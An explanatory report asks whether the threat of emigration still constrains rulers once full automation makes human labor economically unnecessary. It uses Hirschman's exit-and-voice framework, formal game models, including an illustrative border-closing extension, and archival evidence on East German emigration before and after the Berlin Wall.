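# Whether leaving a country still puts pressure on its rulers once human labor is no longer economically needed

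## How can leaving a country put pressure on its rulers?

Emigration means leaving one's own country to settle in another. European states long prohibited it in the mercantilist and absolutist eras, and communist states did so again in the twentieth century. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. Many autocracies still practice selective emigration, which means letting some people leave and holding others back. They often do this by requiring an exit visa, a government's permission to leave its territory.

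Restrictions on emigration are commonly explained in economic terms. People who leave take their work, skills and taxes with them, and a government may forbid them to go to avoid that loss. Fear of the same loss can also give a government a reason to govern better. Both effects seem to depend on the ruler's need for human labor. If machines did all the work an economy requires, a ruler might open the border and not care who left.

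### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms used for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when a firm, an association or a state gets worse. Some leave, which is exit. Others stay and try to change things by complaining, protesting, lobbying or voting, which is voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person stay and speak up even though they could leave. Critics later added that many people stay and keep quiet.

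When a public school is failing, some parents move their children to a private school and others complain to the school board. Economists have tended to trust the first response, since a shop that loses customers has a reason to improve. Hirschman doubted that it would work as well for schools, because the parents who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained the most. Leaving puts pressure on an organization only if the organization loses something as a result. A head teacher has to take notice if the school's budget shrinks with every pupil who leaves. If the budget is fixed, departures mean smaller classes and fewer complaints, which officials may welcome.

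Hirschman's book said little about states, but Hirschman (1978) discussed them in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. Its clearest political example is Ireland. After the Second World War, the Irish emigrated in large numbers, mostly from the countryside to British cities. Between 1956 and 1961 the outflow reached 15 per thousand residents a year, the highest rate in a century. People had once called emigration a safety valve, but by the late 1950s they were saying the country was bleeding to death. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home passed without opposition. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to a British economy that had less room for newcomers.

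East Germany faced a comparable outflow in the same decade and responded by building the Berlin Wall. Both governments felt threatened, but only one of them tried to make the country a better place to live. Pressure from departures can therefore lead a government to make staying more attractive or to make leaving harder.

The hope that exit will improve government is much older than Hirschman's terms for it. In 1778 the French economist and former minister Turgot wrote that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Adam Smith explained how exit works for capital. An owner of movable wealth who faces a burdensome tax can take the wealth abroad, and the sovereign then loses the revenue from the workers it employed and the land it cultivated. Rulers who understand this risk tax more gently. Hirschman noted that in the twentieth century capital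 often fled from governments that were trying to tax the rich or carry out social reforms. Exit gives influence to people who are able to leave, and they may want different things from the government than everyone else does.

### What a departure can cost a ruler

If leaving a country puts pressure on its rulers only through the losses it causes them, it helps to separate losses that arise because the person who leaves was working from those that would arise even if that person had never worked.

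| What the ruler may lose | How a departure causes the loss | Does it depend on the leaver's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The leaver stops producing in the country | Yes |
| Taxes | The state can no longer tax the leaver's wages or spending | Mostly; land stays behind, but movable wealth may go too |
| Scarce skills | Hospitals, laboratories and factories lose people who take years to replace | Yes |
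| Soldiers | The army loses recruits and reservists | Yes, for as long as armies need people |
| Public standing at home and abroad | A visible outflow is evidence that life in the country is bad | No |
| Control over secrets | The leaver can pass on what they know to a rival state or the press | On past work only |
| Encouragement to others | Friends and relatives see that leaving is possible, and learn how to do it | It depends on who follows |

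The need for scarce skills has probably done the most to make the economic explanation persuasive. In a passage from *Closed Borders* (1989) that Econlib quotes, the political scientist Alan Dowty observed that Marxist states wanted rapid modernization and so depended on highly trained professionals. But these states cut the professionals' pay and standing while neighboring countries still offered both, so the people they most needed had the strongest reasons to leave. Dowty thought that open emigration might have forced such a state to change its domestic policies, which is the kind of influence Turgot had in mind.

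The last two rows of the table are less straightforward. A retired weapons engineer produces nothing but may still know a great deal, so a government could want to keep the engineer long after it has stopped needing engineers. When a departure encourages others to leave, the ruler's further loss depends on who follows. If ten more people go, the ruler loses whatever those ten were worth. The economic part of that loss disappears when nobody's work is needed, but a political part may remain, because a growing queue at the border is embarrassing even if the economy doesn't need the people in it.

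Emigration also benefits rulers. Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, argue that autocrats balance several motives when they choose their emigration policy. Emigration can leave behind a more loyal population, and it can bring in investment, trade and remittances, the money that emigrants send home. Rulers respond to the balance of gains and losses, and even in an economy that runs on human labor, they gain more than they lose by letting some citizens leave.

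### Permission, protection and influence

Discussions of emigration often confuse three questions: whether the ruler lets people leave, whether leaving helps the people who leave, and whether departures, or the threat of them, change what the ruler does. The second question is about the protective value of exit and the third is about the leverage of exit, and either can exist without the other.

Heins (2020) traces Hirschman's interest in exit and voice to his exile from Nazi Germany. Like Hirschman, most young Jews emigrated after Hitler took power, leaving behind a badly weakened community. In 1974, Hirschman wrote that effective voice was no longer a practical possibility for anyone, whether they left or stayed, and suspected that a repressed sense of guilt lay behind his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Emigrating did a great deal to protect the young people who got out, but it put no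 pressure on the regime.

European governments freely permitted the nineteenth-century migration to America, and presumably most of the migrants gained. Yet Hirschman found little sign that it put those governments under pressure. It eased population growth without leaving industry short of workers, and many anarchists and socialists were among those who left. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

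Many of the same states were extending the right to vote during those years. Hirschman suggested that rulers could more safely give the remaining people a say because so many discontented people had left. This was a conjecture, and he looked for other scholars who had explored it but found none. If it is right, emigration changed what rulers did by making them feel secure rather than threatened. Reform that follows emigration is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that rulers were trying to keep people from leaving.

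It can be hard to observe how leaving affects those left behind, as small bands without a state show. Hirschman cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families would leave a chief who was too demanding or failed to find food, and join a band they thought better run. Anthropologists recorded very little about whether the deserted chiefs improved. Hirschman guessed that a departure after a quarrel mostly left the others relieved, and that bands that lost members to a better-run rival had more reason to reform.

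### What counts as full automation

Full automation means that machines can do all economically valuable work and that output hardly depends on human labor. The first condition does not guarantee the second.

The economist Pascual Restrepo's model shows why. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor put into it, Q is the computing power put into it, and α is the computing power that it takes to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the work at all. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Restrepo's sense, arrives once α is finite for every kind of work, physical work included. At that point it is feasible to automate everything. It may still be wasteful to do so, because computing power is scarce and some of it is better employed elsewhere.

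The second half of the definition needs computing power to become abundant. Let H stand for the computing power that would replicate the work of the whole population, and let Q now be all the computing power in the economy. Restrepo shows that labor's share of income in the long run cannot exceed

H / (Q + H)

which falls toward zero as Q grows. Wages do not fall to zero, since a worker still saves some computing power, and on average they end up higher than before AGI. They just stop mattering much to the total. Before AGI, Restrepo's economy can combine labor and computing power by multiplication, so that losing workers makes the machines less productive too. Afterwards the two simply add up, and a worker who leaves subtracts only that worker's own contribution.

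Estimates of computing power suggest that machines able to do any job could exist for some time before human labor became negligible. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, which puts several billion people at around 10^26 to 10^28. The same paper gives about 10^21 for all the world's computers today and as much as 10^54 for the distant future. These figures are crude, and machines may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

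Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter test. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, the research group AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The cost requirement excludes Restrepo's intermediate case, in which a machine could do the job but a person costs less.

Today's automation is partial, with machines doing many tasks and people doing the rest, and it differs from full automation in more than degree. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough, because there is always work left for people. If there is a limit to how complex a task humans can perform, and automation reaches it, wages collapse, which is a gloomier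 outcome than in Restrepo's model. In both models, workers can remain valuable, or become more so, until late in the process. A ruler halfway to full automation might therefore try harder than before to keep the remaining specialists from leaving.

### The argument in four steps

Several writers on AI already make a general version of the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI spreads, draws a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and do not depend on taxing their people's work. Such states become less responsive to their citizens, and a state that runs on AI might go the same way. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Applied to emigration, the reasoning goes like this:

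1. Rulers restrict exit because people's labor is costly to lose.
2. Full automation removes that cost.
3. Rulers will therefore let people go.
4. Leaving will therefore no longer influence what rulers do.

A good deal of history fits the first premise, that rulers care about people leaving because they need their labor. The professionals Dowty describes are one example. Another is nineteenth-century governments, which worried less about emigration while labor was plentiful. But labor may be only one motive among several. If Miller and Peters are right that autocrats weigh loyalty and outside influence as well as economic returns, some restrictions never had much to do with labor, and automation would not remove the reasons for them.

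If the second premise is only about economic output, it is close to true by definition, because output that hardly depends on labor hardly falls when workers leave. But a government can also lose secrets and public standing when people leave, so the premise is far too strong as a claim about everything it loses. A government also has to get through partial automation first, and policies it adopts in those years might outlast the reasons for them.

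Step three requires more than removing a ruler's motive to keep people. A ruler who no longer needs people may not want to keep them, but may also see no reason to change the rules on leaving. The ruler could still grant permission to leave as a favor or sell it as a concession to a foreign government. And being allowed to leave does little for a person whom no other country will admit.

The inference to step four is the weakest. Ireland let its people leave, and their departure changed economic policy, so free exit can coexist with influence on rulers. Departures would lose that influence if a ruler were indifferent to every loss on the list, including the non-economic ones. The premises about labor do not establish such complete indifference.

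Departures can also put pressure on a ruler indirectly, through the people who stay. When people leave, there are usually fewer left to complain, as in the failing school. But Hirschman (1993) found that in East Germany in 1989, emigration and public protest together brought down the regime. Departures that set off protest at home could trouble even a ruler who didn't need anyone's work.

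## When does a threat to leave move a government?

A person's threat to leave can put pressure on a government only if the person has somewhere better to go and the government would mind losing them. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) makes both conditions precise by turning Hirschman's framework into a game between a government and one citizen or group of citizens.

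Their "exit" covers any way of withholding loyalty from a government, including emigrating, voting for someone else, moving money abroad or putting a child in a private school. Here it means only leaving the country. They also drop Hirschman's idea of loyalty as an attachment. A loyal citizen in their game accepts a loss and carries on as before, usually because she has no better choice.

### The moves and the payoffs

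Before the game begins, the government has taken something from the citizen, such as money, a house or a civil right. Clark and colleagues set the value of this benefit at 1 and measure three other quantities against it:

- E is what the citizen gets by leaving. Staying and accepting the loss counts as 0, so E is above 0 if she would rather go.
- c is what it costs her to use her voice. Protest takes time and effort, and under a harsh government it can cost a job or a prison term.
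- L is what the government gains if she stays.

The citizen first chooses whether to leave, stay quietly or protest. If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government returns the benefit | 1 − c | L |
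| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The way to solve such a game is to start from the last decision. By then the protest has already cost her c, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. The government can foresee this. If E is 0 or less, ignoring her brings it 1 + L and yielding brings only L, so it ignores her, however valuable she is. If E is above 0, she will go if it ignores her, and it will have only the 1 it took. Yielding brings L. The government therefore gives way only if

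E > 0 and L > 1.

A citizen who meets the first condition has a credible exit threat. The government is dependent on her if it meets the second, because it then values keeping her more than it values what it took. If L is 1 or less, the government is autonomous and never gives way to her, even if her exit threat is credible.

If she expects the government to ignore her, protesting would be wasted effort, so she either leaves or stays quietly. If she expects it to yield, she compares 1 − c with E. When life abroad is nearly as good as getting the benefit back, or when protest is dangerous, she leaves without protesting, even though the government would have given in. Clark and colleagues use this case to explain why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate when they might have won concessions by staying and protesting.

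| | Autonomous government (L ≤ 1) | Dependent government (L > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No credible exit threat (E ≤ 0) | She stays and accepts the loss | She stays and accepts the loss |
| Credible threat, protest worth its cost (0 < E ≤ 1 − c) | She leaves | She protests and the government yields |
| Credible threat, protest not worth its cost (E > 1 − c) | She leaves | She leaves, though the government would have yielded |

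She gets the benefit back in only one of the six cases. Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by asking how well voice is likely to work. Clark and colleagues think this is backwards, since in their game voice works only because the person using it might leave.

It is easier to tell from events whether citizens can credibly threaten to leave than whether the government depends on them. Anyone who leaves or protests must have had a credible exit threat, but people may leave or stay silent under a government that needs them or one that does not. Clark and colleagues warn against concluding from the quiet of North Korea that its rulers do not need their people. The rulers may need them a great deal and still ignore them because they cannot leave. Most observers thought East Germany's government was fairly independent of its citizens until a way out opened in 1989.

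### When the government can see it coming

A government that will have to return a benefit has little reason to take it. Clark and colleagues therefore add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. They also assume that protest harms the government and that a citizen who has lost nothing prefers to stay (E is below 1).

If the government takes nothing, she keeps her benefit and it gets L. An autonomous government does better by taking the benefit, since it then gets at least 1 whether she leaves or stays. A dependent government doesn't take the benefit if she has a credible exit threat. If it did, she would either protest, and it would get L minus the loss from the protest, or leave, and it would get 1, which is less than L. If she has no credible exit threat, even a dependent government takes the benefit, because it knows she will stay.

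The ability to leave may then influence a government without leaving a trace. Nobody emigrates or protests, and the only effect is that the government doesn't impose a tax it otherwise would have. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". Studies that measure influence by counting protests or lobbying will miss the influence of people like these. They would also miss the loss of that influence until the government began to take things from these people.

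Unlike in the real world, nobody ever protests in this version, because each side knows the other's payoffs. If the citizen is unsure about L, she may protest because she believes the government needs her, then leave when she finds that it does not. If the government is unsure about E, it may give way to someone who was never going to leave. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty tends to help citizens more than governments. If a ruler's need for workers were falling, many people might protest in the mistaken belief that they were still needed, because they would be judging their importance by the past.

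### Automation as a fall in L

Clark and colleagues do not discuss automation, but it would reduce the value of a citizen's work, which would lower L and make a government more autonomous, as they think oil income does. How far L falls depends on what else it includes. Clark and colleagues list political support, legitimacy and continued investment, and ordinary work is at most part of investment. Suppose L starts at 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the citizen's work and 0.6 from everything else. Full automation would lower L to about 0.6, and the government would go from dependent to autonomous. If everything else were worth 1.2, the citizen would keep her leverage even if her work were worth nothing.

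Leaving a country can also be a political act. *Exit as Voice* (2025), an article on Russians who emigrated in 2022 in opposition to the war in Ukraine, argues that leaving can be a form of voice when repression has eliminated the others. A ruler may mind such a departure for reasons unrelated to the emigrant's work.

L and E also differ from one group to another. Clark and colleagues define dependence as a relation between a particular government and a particular citizen or group. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments were responsive to industries that used sophisticated technology, where people had skills they could take elsewhere, and preyed on the rest of the population. Automation would lower L more for some groups than for others, and might raise it for the owners of the machines. A retired schoolteacher's L might hardly change, because the state had already stopped relying on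 the teacher's work.

There is a further complication, which is that L is a relative quantity. It compares the value of keeping someone with the value of what the government took, and automation can shrink both. Clark and colleagues also analyze a version of the game in which the government raises a tax and the citizen can withdraw her assets, though only after one more period at the new rate. If the government gives way, it collects the low rate indefinitely. If it doesn't, it collects the high rate once and then nothing. It gives way when

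δ ≥ 1 − (low rate / high rate)

where δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next period's revenue compared with this period's. With rates of 20 and 50 percent, δ has to be at least 0.6.

This condition does not depend on the citizen's income. If her wage falls by nine-tenths, the amount the government gains by overtaxing it and the amount it loses by driving her away both fall by nine-tenths. Automation would therefore have little effect on her position in a dispute about taxes on her wages. But it would weaken her position in disputes about things whose value doesn't depend on her work, such as her house, her public pension or her freedom to speak.

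People who expect their L to fall have a reason to use their leverage early. Clark and colleagues note that a government's promises are not credible if it may become more autonomous later, and that citizens may respond by withdrawing their investment now. Rulers who need that investment can reassure them by accepting institutions, such as a representative assembly, that limit what rulers can do later. In seventeenth-century England, the crown needed revenue from merchants and wool producers whose wealth was hard to count and tax, so it had to become more responsive to them. Workers in a half-automated economy could try to make a similar bargain while the ruler still needed them, but in the game the resulting rights might not last after the workers lost their leverage.

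### What if the ruler can close the border?

In the game so far, a citizen can always leave, but real rulers can often prevent it. Clark and colleagues say in a footnote that East Germany removed its citizens' exit threat by building the Berlin Wall. Their game doesn't include closing the border as a move, or what a ruler would lose by doing it. The next step is this report's addition to their model, and its numbers are only illustrative.

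Let k be the cost, for each citizen, of keeping the border shut. It includes guards and fences, and also lost trade and trouble with foreign governments. Behind a shut border nobody has a credible exit threat, so the government takes the benefit, keeps the citizen and pays for the guards. It ends up with

1 + L − k.

Suppose E = 0.4, c = 0.2 and k = 0.2. If the border is open, a successful protest is worth 0.8 to the citizen and leaving is worth 0.4, so she protests if she expects the government to yield and leaves otherwise.

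| Value of keeping her | Border open | Border shut | What the ruler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.5 | The government yields and gets 1.5 | 2.3 | Shut |
| L = 0.6 | It ignores her, she leaves, and it gets 1 | 1.4 | Shut |
| L = 0.1 | It ignores her, she leaves, and it gets 1 | 0.9 | Open |

Once L, the government's gain from keeping her, falls to 1, threatening to leave no longer works because the government would not make a concession to keep her. But it keeps the border shut as long as L is greater than k, the cost of the guards, and opens it only when L falls below k. While L is between k (0.2) and 1, people have no influence and are still not allowed to leave.

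Citizens have no actual influence at L = 0.6 or L = 1.5, since the ruler locks them in at both values. Suppose something outside the ruler's control opened the border, such as a neighboring state that stopped turning people back. At L = 1.5, the government would have to change its policies to keep its citizens. At L = 0.6, citizens could escape, but the government's policies would stay the same.

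The citizen does better when she is worth little to the ruler. Behind the shut border she gets 0, whether she is worth 1.5 or 0.6 to the ruler. When she is worth only 0.1, the ruler lets her go and she gets 0.4. Being able to leave therefore protects her only when her threat to leave would not move the ruler. This assumes that E stays at 0.4, which requires another country to let her in.

If k is above 1, the ruler never shuts the border, because guarding a citizen would cost more than giving her benefit back. The threat to leave then gives citizens leverage until L falls to 1, and they remain free to go afterwards. Ireland was presumably in this position in the 1950s, as a democracy with a long-established flow of workers to Britain. The four-step argument about automation therefore leaves out k, which matters as much as L in determining how soon rulers would let people go. Automation could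 also change k. If it made borders cheaper to guard as fast as it made workers less useful, L might never fall below k.

### How sharp are the thresholds?

Most borders are partly open. Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, studied when authoritarian rulers see emigration as a threat and imprison people to prevent it. The model in the article's *Supplementary Materials* includes obstacles that are already in place and visible to everyone, such as a wall or an emigration tax. The regime can also choose to add enforcement that citizens cannot see, such as covert patrols, and each additional unit costs more than the last. It does so only if it prefers to have a potential emigrant in prison rather than abroad. When opportunities abroad improve, more people try to leave and the regime increases this enforcement. Arrests rise, but the number of people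 who get out may rise or fall.

A fall in L would narrow the gap between what a prisoner and an emigrant are worth to such a regime. The regime would reduce its border patrols gradually rather than open the border all at once. The wall would remain, because in this model it does not depend on the regime's current preferences.

The threshold at L = 1 depends on the assumption that the government must return the whole benefit or none of it. Suppose instead that it can return part, and that L is again 0.6. If the government gives back 0.4, the citizen does as well by staying as by leaving. The government keeps the other 0.6 of the benefit plus the 0.6 from her staying, for a total of 1.2, compared with 1 if she leaves. A threat to leave would therefore win her something at any L above 0.4. The government still prefers to shut the border, which brings it 1.4, because guarding her costs 0.2 and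 satisfying her costs 0.4. But the range of L in which exit could have no influence and the government still forbids it shrinks from 0.2–1 to 0.2–0.4. If satisfying her cost less than guarding her, that range would disappear.

An earlier model allows for partial concessions from the start. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, has leaders and citizens divide a policy worth 1 between them. If the citizens leave, they get q_C and the leaders get q_L. Citizens who have not organized receive an offer just good enough to keep them, which is q_C. Citizens who pay the cost of organizing can bargain, and they get

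(1 + q_C − q_L) / 2.

Automation would raise q_L, since leaders would lose less when people left. The share that organized citizens can win would then shrink gradually, and so would their reason to organize. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long pay delays without striking. The delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labor market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

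Gehlbach assumes that the payoffs to citizens and leaders when people leave, q_C and q_L, add up to less than 1, the total they can share if people stay. Both sides can therefore gain if people stay. Full automation might break that assumption. If it did, leaders would rather let people leave than offer them enough to stay.

In Gehlbach's model, leaders can also spend resources to make it harder for people to leave or organize. Leaders always gain from making it harder to organize, but not always from making it harder to leave. People who cannot leave will accept a worse offer, but they are also more likely to organize.

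### Can people gain influence from having no way out?

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa thinks this last effect can be strong enough to overturn the main conclusion of such models. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), he agrees that people have influence when they can leave easily, but adds that people who cannot leave at all may have influence too, because they have the most reason to act together.

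Schoppa borrows an example from Luis Medina's work on collective action, in which a dictator wonders whether it is safe to quintuple the price of water. People cannot do without water or get it more cheaply elsewhere, so the increase hits nearly everyone at once and no one can escape it alone. If a few people protest, others see that they would not be the only ones, and the protest may suddenly grow very large. Social ties also help people organize, so those who have lived beside the same neighbors for decades find it easier than those who come and go.

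A ruler may respond long before a protest is big enough to threaten the regime, because rulers do not know how much people will bear. A careful dictator would double the price of water, then triple it, and stop at the first signs that people were organizing. Peasants rarely overthrew their rulers, but rulers learned from short rebellions which communities could organize, and some cut those communities' taxes in response.

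Combining the two effects, Schoppa expects governments to be most responsive when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, and least responsive in between. When leaving is moderately hard, people are neither mobile enough to worry the government nor trapped enough to organize. Schoppa derived this pattern from reasoning, not data, and the article ends by calling for experiments and observational studies.

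*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) reports a similar result for federations. In its model, member governments enforce the union's rules by threatening retaliation against one another, which also hurts whoever retaliates. A member with a tolerable alternative would leave rather than accept that harm, so punishments have to be milder. Members then break the rules more often, and all of them end up worse off than if leaving had been unattractive. An exit option helps its holder only if it is better than membership. The model shows how a mediocre exit option can weaken a group, but it offers limited support for a claim about citizens and rulers because its members are governments policing one another.

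Schoppa disagrees with Clark and colleagues partly because they start from different assumptions. Clark and colleagues state that they consider cases in which people have no difficulty acting together or have already overcome it. Schoppa mainly wants to explain how people overcome that difficulty, and a closed border is part of the explanation. In their main results, Clark and colleagues also assume that the government knows how its citizens will react, so it has nothing to learn from protest. They treat the conflict as a dispute over a fixed benefit that one side must lose, whereas Schoppa argues that governments often share some interests with their citizens; even a greedy ruler, for example, does not want to tax farmers so heavily that they eat their seed corn.

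Some of the disagreement is about what "exit" means. Schoppa concedes that if the government knows everything and the two sides have no common interests, an organized group still needs something to threaten, such as rebellion or desertion at the next election. Clark and colleagues count a vote against the government as exit. If exit means only emigration, as it does here, people behind a closed border may still be able to withdraw their loyalty in other ways.

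Their treatment of protest matters more. In their game, a protest does the government the same harm whether it yields or not, so that harm cannot affect its decision. Suppose instead that people keep protesting until they win, and that ignoring them does the government an amount of harm p. With the border closed, the government gets L if it yields and 1 + L − p if it does not, leaving out the guards' pay, which is the same either way. It therefore yields when p is above 1. This doesn't depend on L, so people whose work was worth nothing to the ruler could still force a concession if they caused enough trouble. Automation might reduce p too, since a strike does little harm when machines do the work, but people without jobs can still block the capital's streets.

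A ruler who expected such trouble would have a new reason to open the border: to get rid of the people most likely to organize. With L = 0.6 and k = 0.2, keeping people in and then conceding to them gives the ruler only 0.4, while letting them leave gives 1. The ruler would therefore open the border even though L was still well above k.

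## Did East Germany hold people back because it needed their work?

East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) was a communist state from 1949 to 1990. Its citizens could reach the West fairly easily through Berlin until August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, the government decided case by case who could emigrate. Researchers can use its archives, which opened after the state collapsed, to test the claim that rulers hold people back because they need their labor. If the claim is right, the leaders should have worried most about losing people who worked, and after 1961 they should have let everyone else go more readily.

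### The exodus of 1949 to 1961

About 2.7 million people moved from East to West Germany between 1949 and the building of the Wall, according to *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)* from German History in Documents and Images. The historian Patrick Major, in *The Berlin Wall crisis*, puts the loss at roughly one East German in six. As the authorities tightened controls on the border between the two states, more people left through Berlin, where American, British and French forces occupied the western half. An East German could take an underground train there and then fly to West Germany.

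Almost half of the people who left East Germany in 1961 were under 25, and only 7 percent were 65 or older, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone*. In the first six months of that year, 62 percent of those who left had jobs, and more than a third of these workers had been in industry and manufacturing. The other 38 percent of those who left were children, housewives, pensioners and students.

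The people who were hardest to replace left in fairly small numbers. In June 1961 Time magazine reported that more than 16,000 engineers had left since 1954, and more than 5,000 doctors, dentists and veterinarians in six years. At one hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony, 17 top engineers left together and took the blueprints with them. The government had given up its aircraft industry, largely because it lacked workers.

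Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Walter Ulbricht, who led the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED), declared in 1961 that emigration and other Western activities in Berlin were costing the country one billion marks a year. At the end of 1962 the State Planning Commission put the output lost since 1951 at about 120 billion marks, a yearly average more than ten times Ulbricht's figure, as the historian Henrik Bispinck reports in a chapter of Hoffmann, Schwartz and Wentker's *Vor dem Mauerbau* (2003). By then the Wall was standing and officials had a reason to make the earlier losses look large. Neither figure is good evidence of the damage, but both suggest the leadership thought about departures in terms of output.

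East Germany did not always try to keep people from leaving. Bispinck found that in the first years after the war the authorities often welcomed it when people left, because food, jobs and housing were scarce and each departure eased the shortages. They also drove many of these people out. They took the land of more than 7,000 large landowners and dismissed about 80 percent of judges and prosecutors, and many of those who lost their positions went west. As late as August 1952, police headquarters told regional offices to approve any move to West Germany that would benefit the GDR. This early willingness to let people go fits the labor explanation, since workers were not yet in short supply. It also fits a political explanation, because many of those who left early belonged to groups the new rulers wanted to be rid of.

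By the middle of the decade the party had changed its mind. In June 1956 its leadership received the SED Politburo's *Report by the Commission on Questions Concerning Republikflucht* (1956). *Republikflucht*, "flight from the republic", was the official term for leaving without permission, and in German it sounds rather like desertion from an army. The commission counted 270,115 such departures in 1955, 56 percent more than in 1954. Departures rose fastest in the occupations that took longest to train for. The number of engineers who left rose from 805 to 2,028. Departures more than doubled among intellectuals and rose by 88 percent among skilled workers, but by only 18 percent among farmers and farm laborers.

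The commission accused the West German government of luring people away to slow East German reconstruction, weaken East German defenses and supply itself with propaganda. The accusation suggests that the party worried first about losing labor, but also about losing soldiers and damaging the country's reputation.

### Did flight make the regime less harsh?

*Time* also claimed in June 1961 that the open border in Berlin kept the regime "from being as ruthless as they would like". Whenever the communists imposed an unpopular policy, it said, more people left from the group it hurt most, and the country lost more of its workers. If that is true, leaving put pressure on East Germany's rulers for as long as the border stayed open.

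The record offers one clear case, from 1953, of a policy that changed because people were leaving. In May of that year, three Soviet officials reported to Moscow on why East Germans were going and how to stop them, in *Memorandum from General Vasilii Chuikov, Pavel Yudin, and Ivan Il'ichev* (1953). Two weeks later, in the order *On Measures to Improve the Health of the Political Situation* (1953), the USSR Council of Ministers counted 447,000 departures since January 1951 and called them the clearest expression of popular discontent. It instructed the East German leaders to stop forcing farmers into collectives, ease taxes on small businesses, produce more consumer goods, give up severe punishments that were not strictly necessary and stop persecuting young churchgoers. On 11 June the East German government announced many of these changes in the GDR Council of Ministers' *Communique on the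 Meeting of the Council of Ministers* (1953). It even promised to return farms and businesses to owners who had fled.

The departures influenced the Soviet government rather than East Germany's. Soviet ministers treated the flight chiefly as a sign that East Germany was becoming politically unstable. Lost labor was a lesser concern, though they did mention half a million hectares of abandoned farmland. Their list of refugees included 24,000 housewives as well as 18,000 workers, so people whose work the planners did not count could add to this kind of pressure as much as anyone else.

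Restraint after that date is harder to trace to emigration. East German workers rose against the government on 17 June 1953, and Soviet troops put down the uprising. Elke Scherstjanoi and Ralph Sowart, who also contributed to Hoffmann and colleagues' volume, conclude that the party learned from the uprising not to ask too much of the population and to keep workers materially satisfied. The government therefore had reason to be careful even if nobody could leave.

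The 1956 commission responded directly to emigration. It admitted that officials were often bureaucratic and "soulless", that some wages were too low and that illegal measures by the authorities had damaged trust. Some of its remedies were trivial, such as more open-air dancing and a new women's magazine. Others would have limited what the state did to people. The commission wanted the police to interrogate fewer people, officials to stop pressing teachers into political work, and inspectors to avoid alarming staff.

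Figures attached to the same report, however, show that the police were already making it harder to visit West Germany while the commission was recommending better treatment. The authorities refused fewer than one in a thousand applications to visit in 1954, but about one in five in the first quarter of 1956.

The best evidence that leaving put pressure on East Germany's rulers concerns living standards. In a *Letter from Ulbricht to Khrushchev* (1961), written that January, Ulbricht told the Soviet leader that about two million people had left in ten years, mainly because of the West German boom. He said that trying to narrow the gap in living standards had forced his government to spend more on consumption than the economy could afford, at the expense of investment. Ulbricht was asking for a large credit, so he had good reason to stress how little choice he had. But his government's earlier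 policy fits his account. In 1958 the government had made overtaking West German consumption its main economic goal, which Major attributes to the recognition that most people were leaving for a better standard of living.

Major writes that the party effectively had to bribe doctors and engineers to stay, which workers and farmers deeply resented. *Before the Wall* (2002), an article based on the regime's internal archives, argues that the open border also gave ordinary people who stayed some bargaining power, because they could mention that they might leave when they wanted something from an official.

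But the government also adopted some of the harshest policies of the period. In December 1957 it made planning to leave illegally punishable by up to three years in prison. In the spring of 1960 it forced the remaining independent farmers into collectives. Farmers left in large numbers and food became scarcer, as *Time*'s argument would predict, yet the government did not reverse the policy. Between May 1960 and the building of the Wall, the authorities detained more than 50,000 people on suspicion of trying to flee, though by Major's account six got through for every one they caught.

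If the open border had been restraining the government, the government should have become harsher once the border closed, and at first it did. In his *Letter from Ulbricht to Khrushchev on Closing the Border Around West Berlin* (September 1961), Ulbricht reported that workers were now resolving to produce more in the same hours for the same pay, and that the authorities had taken some young people who refused to work off the streets and put them in work camps. In *Unruhe im eingeschlossenen Land* (2011), the historian Daniela Münkel describes how the Stasi, the secret police, used the tense months after August to enlarge its powers. Farmers gave up their remaining hope that the government might undo collectivization.

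Over time the government softened. Corey Ross, in *East Germans and the Berlin Wall*, finds that it gained more control after the Wall but also moved away from revolutionary zeal and toward social consensus. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, whom Hoffmann and colleagues quote, offered a possible explanation. He thought the open border had helped keep the party in power by letting discontented people leave, and that after 1961 the leadership had to make up for its closure with internal reforms. This resembles Schoppa's argument that people who cannot leave may gain influence because their rulers have to live with them.

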